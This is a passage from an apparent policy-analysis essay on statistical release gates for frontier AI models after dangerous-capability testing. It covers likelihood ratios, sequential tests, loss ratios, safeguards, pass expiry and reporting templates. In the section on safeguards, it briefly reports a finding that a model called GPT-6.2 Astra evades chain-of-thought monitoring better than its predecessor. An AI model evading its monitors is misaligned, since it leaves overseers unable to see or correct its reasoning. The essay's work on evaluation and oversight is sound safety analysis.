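All these figures assume that elicitation works. If it has a 10% chance of failing, as in the previous section, the likelihood ratio in favor of the tolerable rate never exceeds 4.4, so no number of clean trials is enough to pass the gate at a loss ratio of 50 or 100. A likelihood ratio of 50 would require the chance of failed elicitation to be about 0.4% or less. Showing this with positive controls would take nearly 750 capable models, and the evaluation would have to detect the capability in all of them. At high loss ratios, a developer can't use clean trials to justify an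 unrestricted release unless it already had good reason to think danger unlikely.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every trial, passes the model if the ratio reaches an upper limit, and fails it if the ratio falls to a lower limit. For error rates of about 5% each, the limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19.

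In the running example, a model that never succeeds passes after 72 trials. Each success divides the ratio by 5, which takes about 39 more failures to offset. A model that succeeds once therefore needs 111 failures to pass, and one that succeeds twice needs 150. If the second success comes within the first eight trials, the model fails the evaluation immediately.

Wald's limits give the error rates only approximately, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. The exact missed-danger rate is 5.0%, and the exact false-alarm rate is 2.9%. The test takes about 113 trials on average for a model with a 1% success rate and about 79 for one with a 5% rate. The smallest fixed-length test that keeps both error rates below 5% takes 181 trials.

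The saving at the 1% rate is 38%, close to the maximum of 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for their sequential test. The saving depends on the rates and on the fixed test used for comparison. A model with no ability needs 72 trials here, which is 60% fewer than 181 but more than the 59 needed in the simplest clean-record test.

The test can run for a long time if the model's success rate is about 2.5%, because the effects of successes and failures on the result balance out. Such a model takes about 160 trials on average and passes slightly more than half the time. A developer therefore needs to set a maximum number of trials in advance, and a test that reaches it without a verdict shouldn't count as a pass.

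### Preparing for the worst case

Some people would prefer a rule that doesn't depend on probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If releasing a dangerous model is even slightly worse than withholding a tolerable one, this rule always requires withholding the model. A clean test record can't change that, because a dangerous model could have passed by chance, so the rule gives no reason to run a test.

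A more useful version uses the worst prior in a stated range. Suppose reasonable people's prior odds of danger range from 1:10 to 10:1. The developer releases the model only if the expected-loss rule permits it even under the most sceptical prior, 10:1. With a loss ratio of 50, release requires a likelihood ratio of 500, or 151 clean trials.

The table compares the rules. For the expected-loss and worst-prior rules, the last two columns assume a test of the minimum length with no successes allowed.

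| Rule | Fewest trials that permit release | Verdict on 0 in 100 | Chance that a model with a 5% rate passes | Chance that a model with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, no successes allowed | 59 | Release | 4.8% | 55% |
| Fixed sample, up to four successes allowed | 181 | Unfinished | 4.9% | 96% |
| Sequential, both error rates about 5% | 72 | Release | 5.0% | 97% |
| Expected loss, even odds, loss ratio 50 | 95 | Release | 0.8% | 38% |
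| Expected loss, even odds, loss ratio 100 | 112 | Don't release yet | 0.3% | 32% |
| Worst prior in the range, loss ratio 50 | 151 | Don't release yet | 0.04% | 22% |
| Worst outcome alone | No number is enough | Withhold | 0% | 0% |

### Release with safeguards

Developers can often release a model with safeguards instead of choosing between unrestricted release and none. Suppose safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model, and would cause the users of a tolerable model a fifth of the loss that withholding it would. These figures are invented, but a developer could estimate its own.

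With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, withholding has the lowest expected loss up to 61 clean trials, release with safeguards from 62 to 148, and unrestricted release from 149. The model with 100 clean trials failed the simple expected-loss rule at this loss ratio, but it can now be released with safeguards. At a loss ratio of 50, the two boundaries are 45 and 132 clean trials. The same model passed the simple rule at that ratio, but releasing it with safeguards is still the better choice.

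If there is a 10% chance that elicitation failed, 100 clean trials don't justify even this. The safeguards would then have to prevent at least 93.5% of the harm at a loss ratio of 50 and 96.7% at a ratio of 100. Doubt about elicitation makes the decision depend more on the safeguards and less on the capability test, much as it did for Opus 4.

The safeguards then need their own tests, which can fail in the same ways. OpenAI's monitors for GPT-6.2 Astra read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring. A developer therefore can't assume that safeguards will prevent 90% of the harm.

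### A complete gate

The model counts as dangerous until the results show otherwise. Before the first trial, the developer writes down the claim it hopes to make, for example that the model, under a stated procedure, succeeds at a certain kind of task less than 5% of the time. The developer also fixes the tolerable rate, what counts as a trial and as a success, the loss ratio, the range of priors and the maximum number of trials. It then gives a dated copy to someone outside the company.

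The developer then runs its procedure on positive controls. If the procedure misses too many, the developer must fix it before any clean record can count. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability.

During the trials, the tester keeps a running likelihood ratio, and the loss ratio determines the limits. This example uses a loss ratio of 50, the safeguards described above, and prior odds of danger from 1 to 10 up to 10 to 1. It assumes the controls have made failed elicitation unlikely enough to ignore. After 100 clean trials, someone who started at 1 to 10 would release the model without restrictions, someone who started at even odds would release it with safeguards, and someone who started at 10 to 1 would still withhold it. That last person would accept release with safeguards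 after one more clean trial, and unrestricted release after 188 in total.

When different priors lead to different decisions, the developer should follow the most cautious prior or continue testing. More trials are worth running if the number the budget allows could still change the decision. If it is doubtful that elicitation was adequate, the developer should improve elicitation or the safeguards instead of running more trials.

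This gate also limits how often dangerous models pass, whatever the prior. The sceptic requires a likelihood ratio of 62.5 for release with safeguards and 2,250 for unrestricted release. If elicitation works, a model with the dangerous rate reaches the first ratio in at most 1.6% of tests and the second in at most one test in 2,250. These bounds follow from Royall's limit on misleading evidence and hold even though the tester checks after every trial.

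Withholding a model has to be a real option. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

### When a pass expires

A pass applies to the model with the tools available when it was tested. Suppose better tools double a released model's success rate every six months. After 100 clean trials, the upper bound on that rate is 2.95%, and it would reach the 5% danger line in about four and a half months. After 299 clean trials, the bound would take about 14 months to reach the line. After 59 clean trials, it would take less than three days, so a developer that runs the smallest sufficient test should expect to repeat it almost immediately.

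Tests can also be slow to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all dangers on a single scale of severity and take as their estimate the highest level that the tests detect. Tests for levels above the model's true one always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the probability that they have noticed the crossing of a threshold is

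1 − e^(−kx),

where k is the sensitivity and x is how far the model has gone past the threshold.

At the moment of crossing, x is zero and so is the chance of detection. Suppose the average lag is two months of AI progress. The tests then have a 63% chance of detecting the crossing within two months of progress and a 95% chance within six. A developer that wants a 95% chance of a warning before its model becomes dangerous should therefore set an alert threshold six months of progress below the danger line. This would quantify the margin that Google and the EU code leave unspecified.

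If an evaluation's expiry date allows for six months of AI progress at the current pace, but progress is twice as fast, the date comes three months too late. Bova and colleagues argue that uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and competition between developers both make tests worse at tracking danger. They recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, because tests for severe dangers limit how long a crossed threshold can go unnoticed. Their model is theoretical, and they acknowledge that it will usually be hard to measure how sensitive real tests are.

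A pass should also lapse when the conditions of the test change, for example when the developer allows fine-tuning or gives the model new tools. Expiry dates don't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take the model back, so the margin at release has to cover every improvement users will ever make.

### What the developer should publish

Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a developer would fill in for each model and category of harm before using a result in a safety case. The table shows how some of the fields might be filled in for the running example, with invented entries for the controls, the loss ratio and the priors.

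| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One attempt at a separate task |
| Trials, successes, runs per task | 100, 0, 1 |
| 95% upper bound on the success rate | 2.95% |
| Detection rate on positive controls | 29 of 29, so at least 90% |
| Loss ratio and prior odds of danger | 50; from 1 to 10 up to 10 to 1 |
| Likelihood ratio for a 1% rate over 5% | 62 if elicitation works; 4.1 if it has a 10% chance of failing |
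| Claim licensed | The success rate under this procedure is below 5% |

Another field covers how closely the test resembles real use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent attackers.

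In the last field, the developer states whether it suspects that the harm is too rare for any feasible number of clean test results to rule out. If so, Kaur wants the developer to admit this and name the other evidence it is relying on. The template has no field for an expiry date, and adding one would be useful.

### Who chooses the loss ratio?

One objection is that nobody knows how much worse a catastrophe is than a delayed product, and people will never agree on a figure. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't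 contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The same vaccine might be meant for children or for monkeys, and no single verdict on its safety could suit both uses. This is good advice for evaluators, who can report the likelihood ratio and let a regulator supply the loss ratio. But Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability is itself a decision that the evidence is good enough. Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that values can enter earlier still, using studies in which pathologists disagreed about which rat livers showed tumours. A grader who has to decide whether a borderline attempt counts as a success faces the same problem. If one of the 100 attempts is borderline, the likelihood ratio is either 62 or 12 depending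 on how the grader scores it, so at a loss ratio of 50 the grader's choice determines the verdict.

A fixed error rate implies a loss ratio, so refusing to name one doesn't avoid the judgement. The rule of 59 clean trials, for example, implies a ratio of 11. People who can't agree on a ratio can still report the highest one at which release would be justified. With even odds, this is 62 after 100 clean trials and 2.3 after 20. For the sceptic, it is 6.2 after 100 and 0.23 after 20. A reader who thinks a bioweapon is at least a hundred times as bad as a delay can see that neither record justifies release.

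It also matters who sets the loss ratio. The developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a developer has an incentive to set the ratio too low. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in companies. Such a law could also set a minimum loss ratio for each category of harm.

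### Harmless models that fail

A strict gate will stop many models that would have done no damage. A model with a 1% success rate has only a 15% chance of completing 188 trials without a success. If the developer continues testing after a success, the same model needs about 170 trials on average to satisfy the sceptic for release with safeguards, and about 310 for unrestricted release. This objection is strongest for tests that take days of expert work, because few developers could afford to run hundreds of them.

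But a capability that succeeds only 1% of the time can still cause harm if an attacker can keep trying. A model that can't do the task never fails these tests by chance. Most models that fail can still be deployed with safeguards after further testing.

Withholding a model can also cause harm, so the loss ratio should include that harm. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. If so, delaying such a model hurts defenders as well as the developer's sales, and the loss ratio should be lower. Developers also argue that withholding a model achieves little if a competitor offers a similar one with weaker protections, and Google lists this among the factors it may consider. The argument can be correct in a particular case, but every developer can make it about its competitors. A developer that wants to rely on it should include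 it in the loss ratio before the test, so that it can't use the argument afterward to justify releasing a model that failed.
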